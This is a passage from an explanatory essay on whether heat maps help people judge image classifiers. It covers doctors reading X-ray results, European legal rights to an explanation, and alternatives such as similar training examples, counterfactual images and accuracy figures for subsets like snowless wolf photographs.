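One can object that testing yields averages, while a doctor has to treat a particular patient, and that heat maps could therefore complement testing. A classifier may perform well at five hospitals and fail at a sixth where technicians place a metal token differently. A doctor who sees the token highlighted on the map could have reason to doubt the result for this patient before anyone has collected enough results to notice the pattern.

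This is a good argument for giving doctors access to maps, but it assumes that they would notice the token and distrust the answer. The age-guessing study is not encouraging, although its participants were not experts and had little at stake. The map would also not help doctors catch a wrong answer that the classifier based on the right part of the lung. A trial could settle much of this by measuring how often doctors override wrong answers and right ones, with and without maps.

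### Legal duties to explain

European law gives some users a right to an explanation. As Bhatt and colleagues note, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations that make certain decisions automatically to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". They must also explain the likely consequences. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether it was postponed too. Neither law prescribes a format, and a heat map could be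 part of an explanation. On its own it would probably fall short, because it marks a region of one picture without showing what the system found there, how much the system's output counted in the decision, or what else led to it.

### What users could see instead

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it could improve a decision, which it can do only if it contains relevant information the person doesn't already have. The paper reanalyses two earlier studies of decisions about text. Explanations reliably helped people recognise deceptive writing, but they mostly added little to what readers could see for themselves when judging whether a text was positive or negative. A heat map that highlights a husky's head likewise adds little, since the user can already see the head.

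Similar training pictures give users something new to compare. Someone who sees a husky next to three training wolves might notice that the eyes and ears differ, or that only the snow matches. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, such pictures gave the best results on ordinary photographs of both everyday objects and dogs. On the dog photographs, people who saw similar pictures were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the automatic rule. But the pictures misled people about adversarial images of dogs, where they often showed a breed almost identical to the real one.

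A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different answer. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of telling a rejected applicant that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan. For the husky, it could be the same photograph with grass in place of the snow, which the classifier now labels "husky". The owner would see directly that the answer depended on the snow, without having to interpret a patch of colour, and would have good grounds to contest the answer. It's harder to produce a realistic counterfactual for an X-ray. Colin and colleagues also describe a study with computer-generated pictures in which neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped people identify what a model relied on.

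The simplest alternative is to tell users how often the classifier is right. Chu and colleagues cite a study on detecting deceptive reviews in which people did best when they saw only the prediction and the model's accuracy. But a classifier can be much less reliable on some images than its overall accuracy suggests. The repaired husky classifier is 91.4% accurate overall. Its "wolf" answers are right in 437 of 442 cases with snow but only 20 of 58 without it, so a user with a photograph without snow needs the second of these figures.

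Such a statement could read: "In tests on photographs without snow, 20 of 58 'wolf' answers were correct." With 58 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 47%, but even at 47% the user would have good reason to get a second opinion. The organisation would first need an engineer to find out that snow matters, possibly with a heat map, and to sort the test photographs accordingly. It would also have to update the figure for each place where people use the classifier, because every "wolf" answer is wrong at a shelter with no wolves.
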